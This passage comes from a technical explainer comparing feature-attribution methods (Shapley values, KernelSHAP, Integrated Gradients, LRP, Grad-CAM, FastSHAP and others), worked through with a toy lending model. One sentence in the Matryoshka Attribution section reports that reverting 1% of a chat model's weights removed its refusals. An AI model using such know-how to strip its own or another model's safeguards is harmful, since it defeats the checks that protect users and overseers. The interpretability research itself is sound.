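A contributes more than B to the score, but they are equally necessary for approval. The Shapley values for the score and those for the decision are both correct. An applicant who wants to know why the lender said yes needs the values for the decision, while someone who wants to know how the lender's model rates applicants needs those for the score. The methods are black-box in both cases, so a reader cannot judge from that fact alone how much an explanation could reveal.

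Occlusion works particularly badly on decisions. If the lender approved any score of 0.40 or more, the applicant would keep the approval after losing A or B alone, but not after losing both. Occlusion would therefore give all three entries 0, as though none of them affected the decision. The Shapley values would still be 0.50 for A and 0.50 for B, because their calculation also includes applications with both entries removed.

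### The cost in queries

Occlusion takes little compute. A form with d entries needs d + 1 queries. For a picture, the number depends on the size of the square and how far it moves at each step. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a version of occlusion that moves a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 441 positions if the square stays inside a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

Calculating exact Shapley values for d features requires the model's output for every subset of features, which takes 2^d queries with a single reference input. Three features require 8 queries, ten require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million. If the method averages over 100 background inputs, ten features require about 100,000 queries. Aas and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable beyond about ten features, and Sarpong and Commey put the limit at about twenty.

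One way to avoid this computation is to sample some of the possible orders at random, but this adds noise. A single order for the lender's model gives A either 0.20 or 0.40 instead of the correct 0.30, so the typical error is 0.10. With 100 random orders, the typical error falls to about 0.01. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

KernelSHAP samples subsets instead, favoring those with large weights. Each subset helps estimate every feature's value at once, which *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) gives as a reason the method is efficient. The estimates converge on the exact Shapley values as the number of subsets grows. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds a version that is easier to analyze and unbiased, so its errors average out to zero. KernelSHAP can still need many queries. In tests by Jethani and colleagues on three datasets with 12 to 96 features,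 it needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match the accuracy of FastSHAP, their trained explainer.

LIME and RISE use similar or larger numbers of queries. With 5,000 altered copies, LIME took less than three seconds to explain a random forest of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop in 2016, but about ten minutes to explain Google's Inception image network. RISE used 4,000 masks for the image network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and that the maps are still sometimes noisy. Faster hardware has shortened the running times, but an outsider who pays for each query or has a daily limit still needs the same number of queries.

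### The reference input still matters

Every method in this group depends on some reference, even RISE, which replaces hidden pixels with black. The choice can change the answer completely.

If the lender's reference applicant had A = 1 and B = C = 0, for a score of 0.50, the applicant's lead would be 0.30, and all of it would be attributed to B. A would get 0 because both applicants have it. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with a model that multiplies two features, and conclude that both answers are valid because they are based on different comparisons. The lender could therefore make A look decisive or irrelevant without changing the model, so an explanation is hard to interpret if its reference is not given.

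Anchors depends on background data in the same way. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's conditions fixed and fill in the rest of the row from a validation dataset. If 96% of the applicants in that dataset had B = 1, the rule "A = 1" would reach a precision of 0.96 and count as an anchor by itself. The explanation would then omit B, even though the lender would still refuse anyone without it.

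### Unrealistic inputs

Mixing the values of two inputs can produce one that could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the method keeps "marital status = never married" and draws "relationship = husband" from someone else's record. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes such mixtures as generally far from the data. The model had no examples like them in training, so its outputs for them may not be sensible. An explanation made from those outputs may describe behavior that never occurs in use.

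Images have the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may classify an oval piece of a photo as a balloon if it appears on a plain background. To explain an image, Anchors keeps some patches and covers the rest with a different photo. Ribeiro and colleagues call the results unrealistic and list finding realistic alterations as an unsolved problem for all methods of this type.

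Strange inputs can still be informative. One image network gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when a few patches of the dog stayed in place and the rest of the picture showed an underwater scene or a human body. Ordinary dog photos would not have revealed this behavior, but it is harder to say whether it belongs in an explanation of the network's prediction for such a photo.

### Marginal and conditional removal

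There are two main ways to fill in missing features from data. Marginal removal draws their values from background inputs, regardless of the features that remain. Conditional removal draws only values that are plausible given the remaining features, so someone who has never married cannot also be a husband. If the features are independent, both methods give the same Shapley values.

To see how they differ, suppose every past applicant had B = 1, while A and C were both 1 for half of them and both 0 for the rest. The average past score is 0.60, so for an applicant who scores 0.80, there is a difference of 0.20 to divide among A, B and C.

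- Marginal removal gives A 0.20 and C 0. The score never changes with C, whatever the method puts in the other entries.
- Conditional removal gives A and C 0.10 each. Once C is known to be 1, A must be 1 too, so learning C first raises the expected score from 0.60 to 0.80.

A second lender could use the same formula with C in place of A, and the two models would agree on every past applicant. Marginal removal would distinguish the models because it would give the whole 0.20 to C for the second lender, while conditional removal would give 0.10 to A and 0.10 to C for both. If the law forbade lenders to use C, an auditor would need marginal removal to see which lender was breaking it. However, marginal removal distinguishes the models by querying them on applications in which A and C differ, which no real applicant has ever submitted.

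Researchers have argued over this choice since 2019. Lundberg and Lee define their values with conditional removal but suggest treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, which amounts to marginal removal. Aas and colleagues argue that this can make explanations very wrong, and they extend KernelSHAP to handle dependent features. Their extension was more accurate in experiments, but they measured accuracy against conditional Shapley values, which assumes that those are the right values to aim for. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue from the theory of causality that dropping a feature should mean intervening on the model's input, as marginal removal does, which would make the shortcut correct and the attempts to improve it mistaken.

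*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that conditional removal can give a non-zero value to a feature that the model never uses. C's value of 0.10 is an example. Marginal removal, however, relies on impossible inputs. *Explaining by Removing* favors the conditional approach, arguing that only this approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal removal for explaining a model and conditional removal for exploring relationships in the data.

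That advice favors marginal removal for a borrower or an auditor asking what a particular model does with its inputs. Recent practice also tends to favor it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal removal by default, though it calls the question unsettled. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) also uses it by default and tests conditional removal separately. People may also find such explanations easier to follow. In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant that draws every missing feature independently as the clearest. That variant also produces the most unrealistic inputs, so its clarity is not evidence that its scores are reliable.

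Marginal removal needs only queries and some background inputs, while conditional removal requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is difficult when there are many of them. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers several ways to make that estimate. One is to train a model that fills in plausible values and then query the target as before. Another is to train a surrogate like FastSHAP's and query that instead. A conditional version of KernelSHAP may therefore need both training and a surrogate.

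## What do gradients, activations and weights make possible?

Someone who can see inside the lender's model does not need eight altered applications to find out how much each entry matters. The slopes of the formula give that information directly. A yes-or-no entry has no slope, so suppose that A, B and C can take any value from 0 to 1. The slopes are then

∂f/∂A = 0.20 + 0.20B, ∂f/∂B = 0.10 + 0.20A and ∂f/∂C = 0.

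The internals a white-box method uses determine which models it can explain. Some methods need only gradients, which any differentiable model has. Others need parts that exist in only one kind of model, such as attention weights or the branches of a decision tree.

### Plain gradients

The simplest white-box explanations need only a forward pass through the network, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input feature). A saliency map shows the size of each slope, while "gradient times input" multiplies each slope by the feature's value.

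The applicant has A = B = C = 1, so gradient times input gives scores of 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0 for C. Occlusion gave the same scores, which double-count the bonus for having both A and B.

The two methods agree here because the lender's score changes in a straight line when one entry changes and the others stay fixed. Most networks do not behave like this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common network function, turns negative numbers into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature. A lender that capped its scores at 0.70 would create the same problem, since small changes to this applicant's entries would no longer change the score.

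Slopes in deep networks are also noisy. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the saliency maps of many randomly altered copies of the input.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the flat-slope problem by averaging the slopes along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the reference to the input. For the lender, all three entries equal α at that point, so the slopes are 0.20 + 0.20α for A, 0.10 + 0.20α for B and 0 for C. Their averages along the path are 0.30, 0.20 and 0, which match the Shapley values and add up to 0.50. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness whenever the model's output is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere.

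For this formula, a single gradient is enough. Halfway along the line, where A = B = C = 0.5, the slopes for A, B and C are exactly 0.30, 0.20 and 0. One forward and one backward pass therefore give the same result as eight black-box queries.

If the lender's software accepted fractions, an outsider could also measure these slopes with four queries. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the same approach would take more than 150,000 queries instead of one backward pass.

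Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values here because each entry appears at most once in any term of the lender's formula, and both methods divide a product of such entries equally when the reference is 0. The midpoint shortcut also requires that no term multiply more than two entries. If the formula had an extra term 0.12ABC, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values would both give each entry another 0.04, but the midpoint gradient would add only 0.03.

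Suppose the lender replaces AB with A²B. The model's output stays the same for every yes-or-no answer, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so the Shapley values are still 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Integrated Gradients gives A 0.33 and B 0.17, because it also uses gradients at values between 0 and 1, where the two formulas differ, even though no real applicant has such values.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where the methods disagree more sharply. The model returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the reference is 0 for both, and the input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. They call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

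Other paths from the reference to the input also give scores with the right total. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Shapley values average over many paths that each change one feature at a time. Sarpong and Commey list further options, including paths that gradually remove blur from an image.

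Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The user can check the result by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′), and add more points if they differ.

Integrated Gradients works on any differentiable model without changing it. For text, the method interpolates between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into, because there is no value halfway between two words. Someone who can send only whole tokens cannot measure gradients at the points between embeddings, so queries cannot replace gradient access in this case.

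The choice of reference is also less obvious for text than for a loan form. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, lists all-zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text as options, and says the choice can change the scores dramatically. The points along the line may not correspond to any real word. A 2024 variant follows a curved path that stays closer to the embeddings of actual words.

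### DeepLIFT and LRP

DeepLIFT compares the activations for the input with those for a reference. For each neuron, it divides the change in output by the change in input and uses this ratio in place of the slope. In the flat-slope example, moving x from 0 to 2 changes the input of the ReLU from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by the change of 2 in x gives x the full credit of 1. The calculation takes one backward pass.

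Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It repeats this until it reaches the input. The amount that a neuron receives is its relevance, R. In an ordinary linear layer, neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the layer above, zⱼ is the total input to neuron j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same from one layer to the next:

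Σᵢ Rᵢ (lower layer) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (upper layer) = f(x).

Constants added inside the network also receive some of the relevance, so the totals match only if the calculation includes their share. The user does not have to supply a reference, but the formula implicitly uses one. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the formula by comparing each layer's inputs with zero.

LRP divides the applicant's whole score of 0.80, including the 0.30 that every applicant gets. The split depends on how the model multiplies A and B, and on which rule LRP uses for products.

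| How the model computes the score, and the rule for products | A | B | C | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AB and divides its relevance equally | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Uses AB, treats A as fixed and gives all the relevance to B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Uses A(1 + B) and divides its relevance equally | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |

The third row rewrites 0.20A + 0.20AB as 0.20A(1 + B), which has the same value for every applicant. Every row adds to 0.80, so the conservation rule cannot show which row is right.

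Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP and DeepLIFT for this reason. They argue that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical attributions, since training could have produced either one. This objection is strong if we want to know what the lender's decisions depend on, but weaker if an engineer wants to know how one particular network arrives at its output, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

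According to Sarpong and Commey, the LRP rule above is equivalent to gradient times input for ReLU networks without added constants, and one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients when it takes many small steps.

### What happens when a network has a new kind of layer

Gradient methods can handle a new kind of layer with little trouble, because training the network already requires that layer's gradients. LRP needs a rule worked out for the layer, so *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes the method as model-specific.

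This can take a lot of work in transformers. For each token, an attention layer computes a set of attention weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the tokens' "value" vectors, lists of numbers that carry information about each token. The attention weights and the values both depend on the input, so their product presents the same choice as AB in the lending example.

A 2022 version of LRP, conservative propagation (CP-LRP), treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values, as in the second row of the table. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance equally between weights and values, as in the first row, then passes the weights' half back through the calculation that produced them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that AttnLRP can therefore credit a token that only affected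 the attention weights, but CP-LRP can't credit it for that effect.

Normalization layers cause a different problem because they divide a token's activations by a measure of those activations' size or spread. If LRP uses a linear approximation of this step at the current input, the constant term absorbs almost all the relevance and leaves hardly any for the tokens. The usual solution is to treat the divisor as a fixed number, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

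Other omissions took longer to fix:

- Some early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the blocks between attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).
- Later versions still ignored the part of the model that encodes word order, which broke conservation, as *Revisiting LRP* points out.

Researchers have not settled on one set of rules. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a recent method that treats attention weights and normalization statistics as fixed, as CP-LRP does. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that combine text with other kinds of input.

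The choice can matter a great deal for newer designs such as Mixtral 8x7b, which sends each token through a selection of smaller networks called experts. When Achtibat and colleagues tested this model on question answering, the token with the highest AttnLRP score was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

AttnLRP also needs software that supports the model. In December 2025, Lee and Millan Arias reported that the method's own library covered only Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Each model needed a custom copy of its code with modified layers.

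Lee and Millan Arias try to avoid this by writing rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. Their software, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations. They checked it on 15 models, including speech models and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in these models' calculations, and the other 25 steps involved two operations.

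Even this approach needs information that ordinary gradient software doesn't keep. The slope of a + b is 1 for both a and b, whatever their values, so the software doesn't need to store them, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between a and b. DynamicLRP postpones this step until it can recover the values from elsewhere in the calculation.

Lee and Millan Arias call DynamicLRP "model-agnostic", meaning that it is not tied to one network architecture. It is not model-agnostic in the wider sense, because it needs a network made of differentiable operations and so cannot explain a decision tree.

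### Scoring parts of the model

Gradients and LRP can also score a model's internal parts. AttnLRP computes a relevance value for every neuron as it works back to the input. Achtibat and colleagues used these values to study neuron 3948 in one layer of Phi-1.5, a small language model, and found that it responded to text about cold. In another example, they changed a model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching neurons off and on.

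Activation patching tests an internal part of a model directly by replacing its activation with the one from a different prompt and measuring the effect on the output. This takes a separate forward pass for every part. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) approximates the effects for all parts with two forward passes and one backward pass, using LRP rules instead of ordinary gradients. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, its scores had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for the version that uses ordinary gradients.

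Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradient methods can miss parts that affect the output. Their alternative trains a score for each part, and they also apply it to weights. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, restoring 1% of the weights to their values from before fine-tuning was enough to stop the model from refusing requests, and the model kept its other capabilities.

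### Grad-CAM and Grad-ELLM

Convolutional image networks produce feature maps, which are grids of activations showing where a pattern appears in a picture. Grad-CAM needs the maps from one chosen layer, usually the last convolutional layer, and the gradients of the class score for those maps. It combines them as

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖMₖ),

where Mₖ is map k and wₖ is the average slope of the class score across that map. The ReLU keeps only the areas that support the class.

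The backward pass can stop at the chosen layer, so Grad-CAM does not need gradients for the pixels. Its heat maps are coarse as a result. In ResNet50, the last convolutional layer represents a 224-by-224-pixel picture as a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM cannot explain the lending model because it has no feature maps, even though the model's gradients are easy to calculate.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, apply a similar idea to language models that generate text one token at a time. When the model produces a token, each earlier token i gets the score

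Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic).

Here v_ic is entry c of token i's value vector, λᵢ is how strongly the model attends to token i, and w_c is the gradient of the new token's logit with respect to entry c of the attention layer's output. The method repeats this calculation for each generated token and, by default, combines the scores across 32 layers.

For λᵢ, Huang and Chan replace the model's real attention weights with similarity scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because the real weights often concentrate on a few tokens. They say this brings out tokens that resemble the attended ones and probably contain similar information. A token can therefore get a high score even if its real attention weight is close to zero.

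Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama and Mistral models with five datasets. For the first measure, they kept tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to stay, and checked how well the model preserved its original output. For the second, they removed high-scoring tokens and checked how much the output changed. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both measures for Llama and on the first measure for Mistral.

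However, random scores came second on both measures for Llama, ahead of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and every other established method in the test. Random scores came first on the second measure for Mistral, at 0.548 compared with 0.491 for Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads importance more evenly across the text. Another possibility is that the measures reward scores for being spread out, in which case Grad-ELLM's lead is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful.

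Grad-ELLM needs gradients and attention layers, so outsiders can run it only on models with published weights.

### What attention weights show

Attention weights show how much a layer drew on each position, but not what it took from there. For example, if a layer gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their values are 0 and 5, the result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, all of it from the token with the smaller weight. The weights are still tempting as an explanation because the model has already computed them and they add up to 1.

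Later layers make the weights harder to interpret, because by then each position already contains information from many tokens. Attention rollout tries to trace this mixing back to the original tokens by multiplying the weights of successive layers:

rollout(l) = ½(W(l) + I) × rollout(l − 1)

W(l) is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The table I represents each token keeping its own information, since a transformer adds each layer's output to its input.

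Rollout needs no gradients, but it works only on models with attention. It assumes that layers mix tokens in simple proportions, and it ignores the value vectors and all the processing between attention layers. It also produces the same map whichever output the user wants to explain. If a transformer chose between "approved" and "refused", rollout could not show which words counted for approval and which against it.

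Bau Lab's notes say that rollout agrees with gradient methods and token-removal tests better than raw attention weights do. They also describe a 2019 study in which attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, and very different weights could produce the same prediction. Attention weights are still useful for narrower questions, such as whether a layer attends to padding that should have no effect.

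### Memory and engineering costs

White-box access first requires enough memory to run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights needs 16 gigabytes before it processes any text. A backward pass also needs activations from the forward pass. Software can save memory by storing only some of these activations and recalculating the rest, which for LRP means two forward passes instead of one.

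Lee and Millan Arias measured peak memory on an image transformer. AttnLRP used 0.96 gigabytes, DynamicLRP used 1.6, and gradient times input used 2.1. Integrated Gradients needed more than the 12 gigabytes available. Processing the points along its line one at a time would take less memory but more time.

Memory is a particular problem with long texts. When *StreamBP* (2025) profiled the training of a four-billion-parameter model on 8,192 tokens, memory use peaked because the model computed logits for every position. Explaining a single output token requires logits for only one position, so it can avoid most of that peak.

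Attention weights take up even more space. For 8,192 tokens, each attention head has a table of 67 million weights. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need about 137 gigabytes to store all the tables at two bytes per weight. Rollout can process one layer at a time, but it still needs software that produces the tables.

Fast attention software avoids creating the full table of attention weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, documentation for a widely used model library, explains that basic attention stores this table, while optimized versions rearrange the same calculation to use less memory. Explanation methods may therefore have to run on a slower setup than the one that serves customers. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences across the turns of a conversation, used basic attention for all four of its models because its attribution code was incompatible with the fast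 version.

Gradients can still be worth the extra memory when there are many parts to score. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) used them to narrow down which attention heads to test individually, cutting the estimated work for one model from 5,824 GPU hours to 175.

### TreeSHAP

None of these gradient methods works on a decision tree. Suppose the lender's tree checks A, then B, and ends in four leaves with scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80. Its score for each applicant matches the formula's, but gradient times input would give every entry 0 because the tree's score is constant within each leaf.

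TreeSHAP uses the tree's structure instead. No branch uses C, so its Shapley value is 0 without further calculation. With the reference applicant A = B = C = 0, the four leaves are enough to calculate the Shapley values of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B.

The path-dependent version uses past applicants instead of a chosen reference. When an entry is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. If a quarter of the past applicants ended up in each leaf, the calculation goes as follows:

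- With nothing known, the expected score is 0.50.
- With only A = 1 known, it is the average of 0.50 and 0.80, or 0.65.
- With only B = 1 known, it is the average of 0.40 and 0.80, or 0.60.
- With both known, it is 0.80.

Learning A first adds 0.15, and learning it after B adds 0.20, so its Shapley value is their average, 0.175. B's value, calculated the same way, is 0.125. The two values add up to the applicant's lead of 0.30 over the average past applicant.

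For larger trees, TreeSHAP tracks many feature combinations at once as it moves down the branches. The amount of computation depends on the number and depth of the branches, whereas the exact black-box calculation doubles with each extra feature. For models that add together the outputs of many trees, such as random forests and boosted trees, TreeSHAP explains each tree separately and adds up the scores.

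## Which methods must be trained before they can explain anything?

KernelSHAP starts over for every input, even if it has just explained an almost identical one. A trained explainer avoids this repetition by learning from many inputs in advance. Researchers call this amortization because it spreads one large computation over all later explanations.

L2X, INVASE, REAL-X, CXPlain, FastSHAP and the energy-based explainer for text can all be trained using only the target model's outputs. Other methods need both training and access to the target's internals.

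### Selectors and predictors

INVASE and REAL-X, like L2X, each train a selector to pick features and a predictor to work from them. Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, compare how the three methods do this:

- With L2X, the user has to choose the number of features beforehand. Keeping or dropping a feature is an all-or-nothing choice with no slope, so L2X uses a smooth approximation of it during training.
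- INVASE lets the number vary by adding a penalty for each selected feature. It trains the selector by reinforcement learning, which rewards selections that work well and takes much longer.
- REAL-X also lets the number vary, but it trains the predictor first, on randomly chosen features, and the selector afterwards.

CXPlain trains a network, without a selector, to reproduce explanations that a slower method has computed for a training set. Jethani and colleagues point out that this could in theory work with any attribution method, but that computing exact Shapley values for a large training set would take too much computation. They designed FastSHAP to train without those exact values.

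### How FastSHAP learns Shapley values

FastSHAP trains one network, φ, to keep KernelSHAP's weighted squared error small across many inputs at once. The network takes an input x and a class y and returns a score for each feature. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x, y; θ))²],

where θ stands for the network's weights and the inner sum covers the features in S. The average E runs over training inputs, randomly chosen classes and random subsets S, which FastSHAP draws in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. As before, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

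The scores should also satisfy completeness, so they have to add up to v(all) − v(∅). FastSHAP can enforce it by sharing any gap equally among the d features:

corrected φᵢ = φᵢ + [v(all) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ] / d

Suppose that, early in training, the network gives the loan applicant scores of 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.06 for C. These add up to 0.56, but the applicant's output is only 0.50 above the reference output, so the correction subtracts 0.02 from each score, leaving 0.23, 0.23 and 0.04. If the random subset is A alone, the true change in output is 0.20 and the network's estimate is 0.23. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that error, then repeats the process with other applicants and subsets.

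Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction brings the scores closer to the true Shapley values overall. In this example, the total squared error falls from 0.0086 to 0.0074, although A's score moves further from its true value of 0.30.

The loss does not fall to zero even when the network is perfect. For this applicant, the exact Shapley values are off by 0.10 on four of the six subsets, for an average squared error of about 0.0067. A user therefore cannot judge the explainer's accuracy from the loss alone. Jethani and colleagues judged accuracy on tabular data by comparing the explainer's scores with those from very long runs of KernelSHAP.

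By default, v(S) comes from a surrogate model that can handle missing features. FastSHAP trains it before the explainer, in three steps:

1. Query the target on a complete input and record the class probabilities.
2. Hide a random set of features behind a marker that never occurs in real data.
3. Adjust the surrogate so that its output for the partly hidden input moves closer to the recorded probabilities.

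The surrogate is trained on many inputs that share the same visible values but differ in their hidden ones, so its best prediction is the target's average output over those inputs. Averaging this way is conditional removal, so FastSHAP can give credit to an entry such as C that the lender's formula ignores.

Training the explainer without the surrogate, for marginal removal, takes many more queries to the target.

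### Training on rough estimates

Even training a network directly to reproduce explanations does not require exact Shapley values. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains the network on quick, noisy estimates instead.

For the lender's model, a single random order of adding the entries gives A either 0.20 or 0.40, with equal probability. A network trained on many such estimates cannot predict which value will come up, so it minimizes its squared error by predicting their average, 0.30, which is the Shapley value. Random noise in the estimates only slows training, as long as they are right on average. If every estimate were 0.05 too high, the network would learn 0.35, and more training would not correct it.

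Covert and colleagues tested this on photos divided into 196 patches. Networks trained on KernelSHAP or random-order estimates were much more accurate than those estimates. A third estimator, SGD-Shapley, has a systematic error, and networks trained on its estimates performed poorly, as the theory predicts.

They also compared the methods with equal compute. KernelSHAP got 2,440 altered copies per image, while the trained explainer's estimates used 2,257, which left enough compute to train it. The explainer had lower error than KernelSHAP for sets of 250 to 10,000 images, and its accuracy was similar to FastSHAP's. Training on LIME's scores also helped, but was harder because their scale varies between inputs.

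Amortization also works for scoring training examples by their effect on a model's accuracy, which normally requires retraining the model on many different subsets of the data. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, estimates from five samples per example had a correlation of 0.58 with near-exact scores, while the predictions of a network trained on those estimates had a correlation of 0.81. Amortization reduces the computation needed, but it still requires the training data and the means to retrain the model.

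One practical difficulty is that users cannot easily tell in advance how much computation the estimates need for a given level of accuracy.

### When training pays for itself

Jethani and colleagues published running times in 2021 for two image datasets, using one graphics processor. On Imagenette, KernelSHAP took 1,089.5 minutes to explain 1,000 images. FastSHAP took 146.49 minutes to train and 0.04 minutes to explain them. The total times are equal when

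146.49 + 0.00004n = 1.0895n,

so FastSHAP is faster from the 135th image. The table repeats the calculation for methods that use the target's gradients.

| Method | Minutes per 1,000 Imagenette images | Images before FastSHAP is faster: Imagenette | Images before FastSHAP is faster: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,089.50 | 135 | 1,529 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | About 166,000 | About 800,000 |
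| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | Over 560,000 | About 2 million |

The CIFAR-10 figures are higher mainly because FastSHAP took 693.57 minutes to train on that dataset, which has about five times as many training images.

Someone with access to the model's internals therefore has little reason to train an explainer just to save time, unless they specifically need Shapley values. Without that access, they cannot run Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients, so the relevant comparison is with KernelSHAP.

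For an outsider who pays per query, training can become worthwhile even sooner. FastSHAP's default version queries the target once for each complete training image, or 9,469 times on Imagenette. KernelSHAP's standard setting for images with 196 parts queries the target on 2,440 altered copies of each image, so explaining four images takes more queries than training FastSHAP. The outsider needs a suitable set of training images first.

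### When the selection gives away the answer

Training a selector and a predictor together can produce explanations that predict the decision accurately but are worthless. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more, so an applicant needs A = B = 1. The selector receives the whole form but can pass only one entry to the predictor, with the other two marked as hidden. No single entry is always enough to determine the decision.

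The two networks can still be right every time. The selector passes C to the predictor if the lender approved the application and A if the lender refused it, and the predictor learns that a visible C means "approved". The user then sees C marked as the important entry for every approved applicant, although C has no effect on the score.

Neil Jethani and colleagues described this problem in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). In their experiments on handwritten digits, a selector and predictor trained together reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image. The selector conveyed the digit through its choice of pixel, which could be part of the black background, whose value gives almost no information about the digit.

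Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath turn this into a test in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024). An explanation is "encoding" if knowing which features the selector chose helps predict the output beyond what their values reveal. If all eight versions of the lending form are equally common, an applicant with C = 1 has a 25% chance of approval. If we also know that the selector chose C, the chance is 100%.

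Encoding can be harder to spot when the selected features do matter. *Have We Learned to Explain?* gives the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use troponin to choose the right image and then show only that image, so the doctor never learns that the blood test influenced the explanation.

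REAL-X is designed to prevent this by first training the predictor on random selections and then keeping it fixed, so it cannot learn a code from the selector. In the lending example, a predictor given only C = 1 would assign approval a probability of 25%, so passing it C would no longer help.

### Random replacement in Hide&Seek

*Hide&Seek* keeps joint training but changes the value the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature. Ellinson and colleagues explain the problem with a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days, so temperature matters every day. But if the software replaces hidden values with 0, the selector can hide the temperature on all warm days, and the predictor learns that 0 means "warm". The explanation then omits temperature on those days with no loss of accuracy.

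Hide&Seek replaces hidden values with random draws from the data, so a hidden temperature looks like an ordinary one. It also lets the selector hide part of a feature:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

Here xⱼ is the real value, x̂ⱼ is the random one, and mⱼ is a number from 0 to 1 that the selector outputs. The predictor receives only zⱼ. A penalty on large values of mⱼ, which grows during training, pushes the selector to keep only the values the predictor needs. Because mⱼ varies smoothly, ordinary gradient descent can train both networks at once.

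The tests used artificial data in which one "switch" feature determined which other features mattered. The table shows how often each method selected the switch, which was always important, and how long the method took to train on 10,000 examples and explain another 10,000.

| Method | Selected the switch feature | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | About 58% | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |
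| REAL-X | 100% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| INVASE | About 51% | 1 hour 19 minutes |

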